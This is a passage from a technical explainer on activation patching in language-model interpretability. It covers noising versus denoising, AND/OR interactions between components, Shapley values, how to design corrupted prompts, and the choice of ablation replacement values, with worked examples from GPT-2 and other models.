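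Restoring a whole block can also be too coarse to show which part of it matters. In *mixture-of-experts* models, the MLP block consists of many parallel networks called experts, and each token uses only a few. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) noised the subject and restored expert outputs at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 accounted for about half of its block's effect. In Mixtral, restoring the selected expert helped less on average than restoring the other active expert in the same layer, and the effect came from the two together.

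Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, did not use noise. They took 2,000 facts known to Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 known to Qwen3 8B, and paired each subject with another of the same type and length, such as Angela Merkel with Bill Gates. First they copied the subject's state at one layer into all later layers, so that those layers could add nothing to it. The earliest layer they could copy from with the model still answering correctly was, on average, 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3.

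Hochman and colleagues then searched for the layers the model needed to reach that point, skipping as many as possible and filling the gaps with activations from the other subject. Almost all facts needed several layers, and 33.1% of the paths in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer along the way. These results agree with the original account that recall at the subject builds up over several layers and finishes fairly early. They patched whole layers, so the experiment does not test the role of the MLP blocks.

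Their results do count against the idea that each fact has a single location. When they let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3. These paths ended on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen3. The depth again depended on the procedure. When they filled the gaps with the subject's own earlier state instead of the other subject's activations, the paths ended at layers 17.7 and 20.9, although they contained about the same number of layers. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these deeper paths in ordinary runs or only when an intervention blocks the earlier ones.

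## Noising, denoising and interactions between components

Causal tracing is a form of *denoising*, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find the ones that restore the right answer. The opposite, *noising*, puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find the ones that break it. Neither requires random noise, since the corrupted run can use a second prompt. The two methods often pick out different components because the effect of changing one component depends on the state of the others.

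### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of which activations are *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of which are *necessary* to maintain it. An activation can be one without being the other. If two heads each supply the name "Paris", restoring either one may be sufficient, but neither is necessary. If a neuron fires only when it receives signals from two heads, both are necessary, and restoring only one has no effect.

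Both terms are relative to a pair of prompts, because patching tests only what differs between them. Patching a single activation from "Angela Merkel is the leader of" into a corrupted run on "Joe Biden is the leader of" may change the model's answer from "America" to "Germany". That activation is sufficient only because the components that steer the model towards countries were already working normally in the corrupted run.

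### The algebra of AND and OR

Take two components, a and b, and give each the value 1 when it is clean and 0 when it is corrupted. Let the output be

f(a, b) = αa + βb + γab

Here α and β are what each component contributes by itself, and γ is the *interaction*, which counts only when both are clean.

- Denoising a starts from f(0, 0) = 0 and moves to f(1, 0) = α, so its effect is α.
- Noising a starts from f(1, 1) = α + β + γ and moves to f(0, 1) = β, so its effect is α + γ.

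The two effects differ by exactly γ. Three simple cases show what this means in practice.

| Relation between a and b | α, β, γ | Effect of denoising a | Effect of noising a | Direction that finds a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the output needs both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Noising |
| OR: either is enough | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | Denoising |
| Additive: each supplies half | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ½ | Both |

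In the AND case, denoising a leaves b corrupted, so nothing happens. In the OR case, noising a leaves b clean, and b keeps the output at 1. A later component that reads a and b and passes on the result shows up in both directions. (Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two cases, but their account of OR twice has "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".)

Philosophers call the OR case *overdetermination*. It can hide causes, as it does when either of the two brain areas can trigger eye movements. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it harms the behaviour or if inserting its active value produces it. He also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of parallel components usually add together, so each component has some measurable effect.

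In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the pattern in the table to classify connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, removing a single OR connection did very little, and removing two additive connections did much more than removing one.

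The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. This pattern is expected if the labels reflect real redundancy and dependence. However, the labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more than the denoising search, some additive connections are labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues made the two circuits about the same size.

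### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda invented a small circuit to show how denoising can mislead. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer then responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

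Noising any part of this circuit (either embedding, the head's output or the neuron) breaks the answer. Denoising one part at a time restores the answer only for the neuron. If the experimenter restores the head's output, the neuron receives "Nobel" with a random second word and does not activate. Restoring the "Peace" embedding fails for the same reason. Restoring the neuron works because the model computed its clean value from the clean head output and the clean "Peace" embedding, so that value already reflects both words.

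Denoising therefore finds a *cross-section* of the circuit, meaning a set of activations that together carry all the relevant information at some stage. Restoring a cross-section is enough to recover the clean answer. The neuron is one cross-section, the head's output together with the "Peace" embedding is another, and the two embeddings together are a third. At the extreme, restoring the residual stream at the last position after the last layer recovers the clean answer on any task, because the prediction depends on nothing else. Successful denoising shows that the relevant information passes through a location, but earlier components may have computed it.

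Noising finds the parts because this circuit is a chain of AND relations, which fails if any link fails. Noising and denoising differ in the same way for single connections, which researchers test with path patching. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". If the experimenter instead noises everything outside the circuit, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean.

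A narrower corruption removes the disagreement. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", then "Peace" is clean in both runs, so restoring the head's output is enough to restore the answer. Since b equals 1 throughout, both directions measure f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = α + γ. This helps explain why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploratory work. They say such changes increase the sensitivity of denoising, which is typically low, and reduce that of noising, which is typically high.

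### Interactions measured in language models

In a real network, a can stand for one component and b for everything that bypasses it. For a head, that includes the residual stream it adds to and the other heads in its layer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect of any head or MLP block equals its denoising effect plus an interaction:

interaction = clean − (clean run with the component noised) − (corrupted run with the component denoised) + corrupted

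Each term is the output of one run. Substituting the values of f gives (α + β + γ) − β − α + 0 = γ. An experimenter who patches in both directions already has all four numbers, so measuring the interaction requires no more runs.

They also derive what controls its size:

interaction = δₘᵀ H δᵦ

Here δₘ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δᵦ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the output responds linearly to the stream. It tends to be small when the two prompts are similar.

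The measurements fit this account. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small once by noising and once by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. For IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The rankings agreed even less in some larger models. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI with unrelated names was 0.15.

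The table gives average effects for six IOI heads in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Effects are measured in logit difference, and a positive effect means the head's clean output helps the right answer.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
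| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

The name movers look like the OR case. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of the 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. Noising head 9.6 raises the logit difference, so a researcher who used only noising might conclude that the head harms the model.

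The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads look like the AND case. They help the model avoid the repeated name, and the corrupted prompts generally contain neither of the names whose logits the experimenter compares. Restoring these heads' signal in a corrupted prompt probably does little because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. All nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in the published circuit rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising.

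Even when noising and denoising agree, either may have missed important components. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the two rankings nearly match, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so patching reveals less about heads that detect repetition.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from known programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between components in 99 of 129 such models, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in trained networks.

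The two directions can also give different results for a whole circuit. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared how much of a behaviour returned after patching clean activations into a corrupted run with how much disappeared after zeroing the same components in a clean run. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results differed substantially in all five cases. Direction may not be the only reason, because replacing activations with zeros can have a different effect from replacing them with activations from a second prompt.

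### From two components to many

The same reasoning extends to sets of any size. Let R(S) be the drop in output when an experimenter noises every component in the set S. Then

R(S) = sum of I(T) over every non-empty subset T of S

For a single component, I is just its own noising effect. For a pair, it is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for:

I({a, b}) = R({a, b}) − R({a}) − R({b})

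For three components, I is the joint effect minus all the single and pair terms, and larger sets follow the same pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this expansion, as do Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

The sign of the interaction depends on whether components are noised or denoised. In the two-component example, R({a, b}) = α + β + γ, while the separate noising effects add up to α + β + 2γ, so I({a, b}) = −γ. Noising both components of an AND pair does less damage than the sum of the separate effects, because noising either one already destroys the output. Noising both components of an OR pair does more damage than the sum, because noising only one has no effect. The signs are reversed for denoising, where a joint effect larger than the sum, as in the layer windows of causal tracing, suggests AND.

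Published interpretations don't always match this algebra. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) studied medical language models by removing influential attention heads and MLP units, separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper calls redundancy. But if either group could fully replace the other, the joint effect would be larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect is more consistent with one group depending on the other, or with the first removal already causing most of the possible damage. The measurement has not been replicated, and the other models in the study showed much smaller interactions.

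GPT-2 small has interactions of both signs. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer endings above 32. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowered their measure of this preference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because the two blocks partly overlap in function. Ablating MLP 0 together with any one of the next three blocks lowered the measure by less than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if those blocks use MLP 0's output.

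Interactions can be larger than the effects a researcher set out to measure. In the same study, noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number can describe the effect of the other 118 heads, because it depends on the state of the circuit. When the circuit is intact, these heads help the model, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, they push the output towards the wrong name, and noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Gong and colleagues found an interaction in the other direction, where intervening on the name movers and their backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

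Measuring every term of the expansion is possible only for small sets. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore often use greedy searches, which try removing components one after another and leave out each one whose removal does little harm. For an OR pair, a greedy noising search removes whichever member it reaches first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit depends on the search order.

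According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a single greedy pass needs a number of tests proportional to the number of components. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed takes a number proportional to the square of the number of components. Even then, the search guarantees only that removing any one remaining component would break the circuit, so a smaller circuit may still exist elsewhere in the network.

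### Shapley values and pairwise tests

One way to summarize all the subsets is to give each component its average effect across them. The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this with a particular set of weights. Let v(S) be the output when only the components in S are clean. In the notation of *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), the value for component i out of N is

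φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is the same as restoring the components one by one in a random order and averaging, over all orders, how much the output changes when i is restored. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total effect, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the output gets zero, and a component's share for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its shares for each.

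With two components, a comes first half the time and second half the time. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of its denoising and noising effects:

φₐ = ½α + ½(α + γ) = α + γ/2

For the AND pair this gives 0 + ½ = ½, and for the OR pair it gives 1 − ½ = ½. Both components get credit in both cases, so the Shapley value includes components that noising or denoising alone would miss. But a researcher who sees two scores of ½ can't tell an AND pair from an OR pair, and so can't tell whether removing one component would destroy the behaviour or leave it untouched.

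An exact calculation is easy when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the effect of an attention head among its query, key and value inputs, using only eight combinations of clean and corrupted activations. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies the same idea to whole attention heads, switching each on or off with a gate and averaging the change in task performance over different orderings of the heads.

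In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B by removing combinations of them. One expert in an early layer was especially important for arithmetic, language identification and factual questions. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing all the other experts in its layer caused no significant drop. On a set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic reduced accuracy by only 14%, but removing the 40 that contributed most made the model fail completely. The scores separated important experts from dispensable ones, but they do not show which experts can replace one another.

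Pairwise tests recover some of the missing information. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, but pairwise tests can miss interactions among three or more components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the third input is random, the output averages ½ whatever the first two are. Some standard pairwise measures therefore give zero for every pair, even though the three inputs together fully determine the output. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, so the pairs appear to interact on their own.

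Aghilar and colleagues propose reporting how much a component helps by itself, along with the least and the most it helps in any combination. Redundancy is how far its help can fall below the value when alone, and synergy is how far it can rise above that value. In the OR case, a helps by 1 when alone and by 0 when b is present, so its redundancy is 1 and its synergy is 0. In the AND case, these values are reversed. The full calculation still requires every subset, and they could do this for ten heads on the IOI task. Head 9.6 again made the prediction worse in its least favourable combination but helped in others.

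For many purposes, adding up a score for each component may still be good enough. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablated random sets of components and used linear regression to fit one score per component. In image classifiers, the sums of these scores predicted the effects of new random ablations well, and better than sums of effects measured one component at a time. But such sums can predict well on average even when particular components interact strongly. If each ablation removes a random 10% of the components, it removes both members of a given OR pair only about once in a hundred trials, so failing to capture their interaction barely affects the overall fit.

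## Choosing the corrupted prompt

The choice of corrupted prompt limits which parts of a network patching can find, because their activations must differ between the two prompts. If a component has the same output in both runs, copying that output from one run to the other changes nothing, even if the model depends heavily on it.

As in the earlier Colosseum example, changing the landmark and changing the language locate different parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda add a third variation. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts that select which attribute of the landmark to recall. None of these pairs would reveal a component that only makes the model predict a place name, because the answer to every prompt is a place.

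### Six ways to corrupt an IOI sentence

An IOI sentence has several properties that an experimenter can change separately. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Change | Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John, John | Mary | Nothing |
| New names | Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | The identity of the names |
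| Swap roles | Mary, John, Mary | John | The identity and position of the right answer |
| Swap positions | John, Mary, John | Mary | The position of the right answer |
| Swap both | John, Mary, Mary | John | The identity of the right answer |
| Remove the repetition | Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated |
| Three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | All of these |

(In the original list, the entry for swapping positions says that the subject and indirect object stay the same, but its example exchanges them. It matches "swap both" here.)

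Swapping only the names' positions leaves "Mary" as the right answer to both prompts. The clean and corrupted logit differences are then about equal, so the denominator of the normalized effect is close to zero, and the experimenter would have to report the raw change in logit difference instead. A patch can still make the model answer incorrectly, because the clean S-inhibition signal steers the name movers away from the second name, which is "Mary" in the corrupted prompt.

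Changing the second "John" to a third name should expose the heads that detect repetition, which a role swap tends to hide. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses this corruption in its IOI templates.

### Noised embeddings and token replacement on IOI

Noise and token replacement gave different results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda also compared the two methods on IOI, where they could check the results against a published circuit. In 500 prompts, they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, the second "John" in the example. They either replaced it with "Mary" or added Gaussian noise to its embedding. They then restored the clean output of each attention head, one at a time.

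Noise and replacement gave nearly the same results when measured by logit difference. Both identified heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helpful and 10.7 and 11.10 as harmful. Only noise identified 3.0, a duplicate token head, perhaps because noise hides the repetition and the role swap does not. The results differed more when measured by probability, with replacement identifying 8.10 and 9.9 while noise did not.

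More worryingly, restoring the clean output of head 0.10, another duplicate token head, made the right answer less likely under noise. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task. It normally attends from the second "John" to the first, but this attention largely disappeared in the noised run. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupts early layers the most. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly.

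They also looked for disruption further along the circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After token replacement, the name movers behaved the same way, but with the two names swapped. Under noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. This split is weak evidence of disruption by itself, because a name mover that was working normally but received no information about which name was repeated might also divide its attention evenly.

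Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend, is a better test. After token replacement, restoring them recovered the entire gap in logit difference (1.04 on the normalized scale) and almost restored the name movers' usual attention. After noise, it recovered only 0.49, and the name movers' attention remained abnormal. If noise had removed only the information about which name is repeated, restoring the heads that carry this information should have worked about as well in both cases. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also causes other corrupted information to reach the name movers.

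The two methods' results differed more on the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. For token replacement, Zhang and Nanda changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01. When they measured effects by logit difference, replacement found five heads, four of which earlier studies had also found. Noise found eight, including only two of those four. On a third task, in which a small model completes Python documentation, both methods found heads 3.0 and 3.6 with every measure. These two heads typically had the largest effects, so strong effects may be less sensitive than weak ones to a poor choice of corruption.

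The experimenter must also choose the strength of the noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing the noise amplitude changed which components of GPT-2 small the search identified as important. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever possible, and noise as a fallback when the prompts can't be aligned or the key tokens have no natural substitutes.

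### Which tokens to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", whichever method and measure they used. They then kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with random ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they measured logit difference, this flagged all three name movers, both negative name movers and no other heads. Adding noise to the same two names gave the same result.

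The structure of the circuit probably explains the difference. When "Mary" is missing from the corrupted prompt, only an output that already contains the name can restore it. The name movers produce such outputs, while the S-inhibition heads only signal where to attend. When the experimenter corrupts only the second "John", both names are still available to copy. Restoring one S-inhibition head can then redirect several name movers at once, while restoring one name mover recovers only its own contribution. As a result, the S-inhibition heads stand out and the weaker name movers fall below the threshold.

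With token replacement and logit difference, the two sweeps together flagged nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Alone, one sweep would have suggested that the task is about choosing between names, and the other that it is about copying them. When several tokens in a prompt matter, Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different ones.

### Designing a pair of prompts

An experimenter should start by deciding which property will differ between the prompts and which will stay fixed. The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. Patching copies activations position by position, so if one prompt has an extra token, every later position receives an activation from the wrong word.

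The token count has to come from the model's own tokenizer. Zhang and Nanda paired "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" because GPT-2's tokenizer splits both into eight tokens. For the greater-than task, they used only years that the tokenizer splits into two two-digit halves.

The corrupted prompt should also be natural, so that the model processes it as usual. In Zhang and Nanda's fact pairs, both prompts are ordinary true statements with the last word missing, and either can serve as the clean prompt. It is worth checking that the model answers the clean prompt correctly and that the corruption changes the logit difference substantially, since otherwise a patch has little to restore.

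Even if the corrupted prompt is natural text, its format should match that of the clean prompt. *CircuitSteer* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B with a related method that looks for features more specific to one set of prompts than to another. In the sycophancy test, the target prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting prompts were passages from Wikipedia or the web, the method found nothing useful because it could not separate features of sycophancy from features of the multiple-choice format.

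If the relevant information occurs more than once, the experimenter has to corrupt every copy. For a task in which the model continues a repeating sequence, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) replaces the informative tokens in every repetition. If only the last repetition were corrupted, the model could still copy the answer from an earlier one. On another task, where the model looks up an item in a list, the corrupted prompt keeps the list unchanged and changes only the item in the question.

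Narrow changes to the prompt suit exploration, but for a confirmatory test Heimersheim and Nanda recommend varying every property that the circuit is supposed to use. If the corrupted prompts swapped the names' roles but always contained a repeated name, the heads outside the circuit would still carry the information that a name is repeated, even after noising. The circuit could then rely on those heads for that information and still pass the test. Using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts prevents this.

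### Tasks without a natural counterfactual

Some inputs have no obvious equivalent of replacing one landmark with another. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studied models that predict a hidden amino acid in a protein sequence. Each sequence contained a segment that occurs twice, so a model could find the answer in the other copy. To corrupt a sequence, the researchers replaced every amino acid in that other copy with its closest match in BLOSUM62, a table that scores substitutions by how often they occur in evolution. This disrupts the repeat but keeps the sequence's length.

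With a gradient-based approximation to patching, Pomerants and colleagues found that about 14% of the components of one model, ESM-3, were enough to keep at least 85% of its performance on identical repeats. However, when the corrupted prompt swaps in a similar amino acid, the comparison can miss a neuron that responds equally to both amino acids, because its activation doesn't change. They found neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids, but this corruption may understate those neurons' importance.

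Adding text to a prompt creates a different problem, because it shifts the position of every token after it. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge ethical dilemmas, with and without a suggestion that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. They gave the model the same written response after each prompt and compared its next-token predictions throughout that response, where the tokens correspond exactly despite the different prompts.

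Im and colleagues then trained a small module to edit the residual stream under one prompt so that the predictions matched those under the other. The edits that mattered most were often at the question or at spaces and punctuation, which gave them specific positions to test by patching the original model. The module is only a rough guide to where to patch, since it removed 47.8% of the difference between the two sets of predictions in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

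Other methods do not need a corrupted prompt. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes two of them. IBCircuit trains a mask that keeps the model's performance while using as few components as possible. CD-T splits each activation into a part relevant to the chosen source and a part that is not, and tracks both through the network.

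On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuit from CD-T scored 0.89 on a patching test and 1.00 on an ablation test. Yet twelve of its top fifteen components were MLP blocks, and the other three were heads outside the published circuit. Three gradient-based methods that use prompt pairs recovered 60% to 67% of the published heads that Seth and colleagues looked for. CD-T may have ranked other components higher because it has no second prompt to hold the rest of the computation constant, so it also picks up components that the model needs for any sentence. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing prompt.

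### Generating prompt pairs automatically

Writing prompt pairs by hand has limited much of this research to a few template-based tasks. Seth and colleagues automate this with three kinds of edits that change the answer. One replaces a named person or place with another of the same type, one replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, and one reverses who does what to whom. Two further edits, paraphrasing and adding an irrelevant sentence, keep the answer the same, so they are useful for testing a finished circuit but not for finding one.

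These edits can change the answer without isolating a single property. In an IOI sentence, replacing "Mary" with "Alice" changes the identity of the answer, while replacing only the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition. Both edits swap one name for another, but they test different parts of the circuit. Seth and colleagues also warn that their edits may have nothing to change in prompts for chat models or prompts about safety, and they recommend that users supply their own pairs in those cases.

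For more structured tasks, a program can generate the prompt pairs and control how they differ. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) generates pairs of logic problems that have the same format and length but differ in a fact or a rule, which changes the correct token at the step under study. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a workshop task that compared circuit-finding methods on a benchmark with a fixed corrupted input for each example, so that differences in the prompts could not affect the ranking.

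Examples in a realistic dataset also vary in length, so position 5 may be a verb in one and part of a name in the next. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) uses a language model to divide each example into labelled spans. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both get the label "subject", and the method averages the scores for that span across examples. The resulting circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well as circuits based on human-defined spans. Examples can therefore differ in length, but the clean and corrupted prompts in each pair must still line up, because the method subtracts their activations position by position.

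Automatic checks can enforce that alignment, but they can't verify that a pair isolates the intended property. In one demonstration, Seth and colleagues paired harmful requests with benign ones to study refusal in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their filter discarded 69 of 334 pairs for mismatched token counts, and the circuit they found recovered 85% of the difference in the model's tendency to refuse. Harmful and benign requests usually also differ in topic and wording, so some components of that circuit may respond to those differences rather than to harmfulness.

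## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Experimenters can take replacement values from a paired prompt, or they can overwrite a component's output with zeros, an average or a trained constant. These choices remove different information, and some pass misleading values to later components, so the same component can seem essential under one choice and unnecessary under another.

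### Six rules

Let A(x) be a component's output on prompt x, M(x) the model's normal prediction on x, and M(x, a) its prediction on x when we replace the component's output with a. Let X and X′ be prompts drawn independently from the task's dataset, π(x) the corrupted prompt paired with x, and E an average over prompts.

| Rule | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X)] |
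| Resample | A(X′), from another random prompt |
| Paired counterfactual | A(π(x)) |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X))] |
| Optimal | the constant a* that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

Li and Janson proposed the last rule in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The loss L measures how far the ablated prediction is from the original one. For L, they use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The average loss under a rule is its *loss gap*.

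The names vary, and many papers call the paired counterfactual "resample ablation". Wang and colleagues used the counterfactual mean in their main test of the IOI circuit.

Experimenters usually calculate a separate mean for each token position, which causes a problem when prompts differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would come from that prompt alone and identify it. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

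### One head under each rule

Suppose a head writes a single number, 8 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 2 when the second name is. Later layers subtract 5 and use the result, 3 or −3, as the logit difference between the first name and the second. No other component indicates which name is right. The first name is right in three quarters of the prompts, and each prompt is paired with one in which the other name is right.

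| Rule | Head's output | Logit difference | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 3.45 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| Resample | 8 or 2 at random | 3 or −3 | 1.02 |
| Paired counterfactual | 2 instead of 8, 8 instead of 2 | reversed | 2.72 |
| Counterfactual mean | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.10 |
| Optimal | 5.98 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Zero ablation does the most damage here because it removes the head's constant output of 5 along with the signal. The resulting logit difference of −5 favours the second name more strongly than any real prompt does. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention, whose sizes depend on the data.

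The difference between zero and the mean can be large in real models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) prunes GPT-2 small for single tasks, working from the last layer to the first and deleting each component whose ablation barely changes the predictions. Deleting a component means removing it entirely under zero ablation and replacing it with a constant vector under mean ablation.

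One task was to complete acronyms, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With zero ablation, the model could be shrunk by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, a model 33% smaller scored 100% on the validation set with only two attention heads and all its MLP blocks. Another, 66% smaller, scored 83.6% with three heads and six MLP blocks.

The pruned models left out many heads that earlier studies had identified. On IOI, with all MLP blocks kept, they contained an average of 57% of the published heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads matter under other replacement rules, but that their average output is a good enough substitute under mean ablation.

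Zero would be a more neutral value in a network trained with *dropout*, which sets random activations to zero during training, because later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to localize.

### Deletion and spoofing

An ablation can harm performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the original output carried, while spoofing inserts misleading information. With spoofing, the new value may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components and create a combination that never occurred in training.

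They call an ablation *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt, and *partial* otherwise. The paired counterfactual is the only partial rule in the table. In the example it deletes no information, because a 2 always means the original value was 8, so all of its damage comes from spoofing. Adding Gaussian noise to an activation is also partial, since the original value is still part of the sum.

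Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the prompt, so if two total ablations of the same component produce different losses, the difference comes from spoofing. In the example, the loss gap is 1.02 for resampling and 0.40 for the optimal constant, so at least 0.62 of the damage from resampling is spoofing. The damage from spoofing has no upper limit. If a model is certain of its answer and depends entirely on one component, inserting the value for the wrong answer gives an infinite loss, while an even split between two answers gives a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69.

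### Why no total ablation has a smaller loss

Let g(a) be the average loss when the experimenter replaces the component's output with a on every prompt:

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

A total ablation uses some value V, which may be random but is independent of X. Learning that V equals a particular number v therefore reveals nothing about the prompt, and the average loss in those cases is still g(v). Averaging over all the values V can take gives

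loss gap = E[g(V)] ≥ g(a*)

The inequality holds because a* minimizes g, and an average of g cannot be lower than its minimum. With zero or mean ablation, V is constant. In the example, resampling sets V to 8 three quarters of the time and to 2 otherwise. Since g(8) is 0.68 and g(2) is 2.04, the loss gap is ¾ × 0.68 + ¼ × 2.04 = 1.02.

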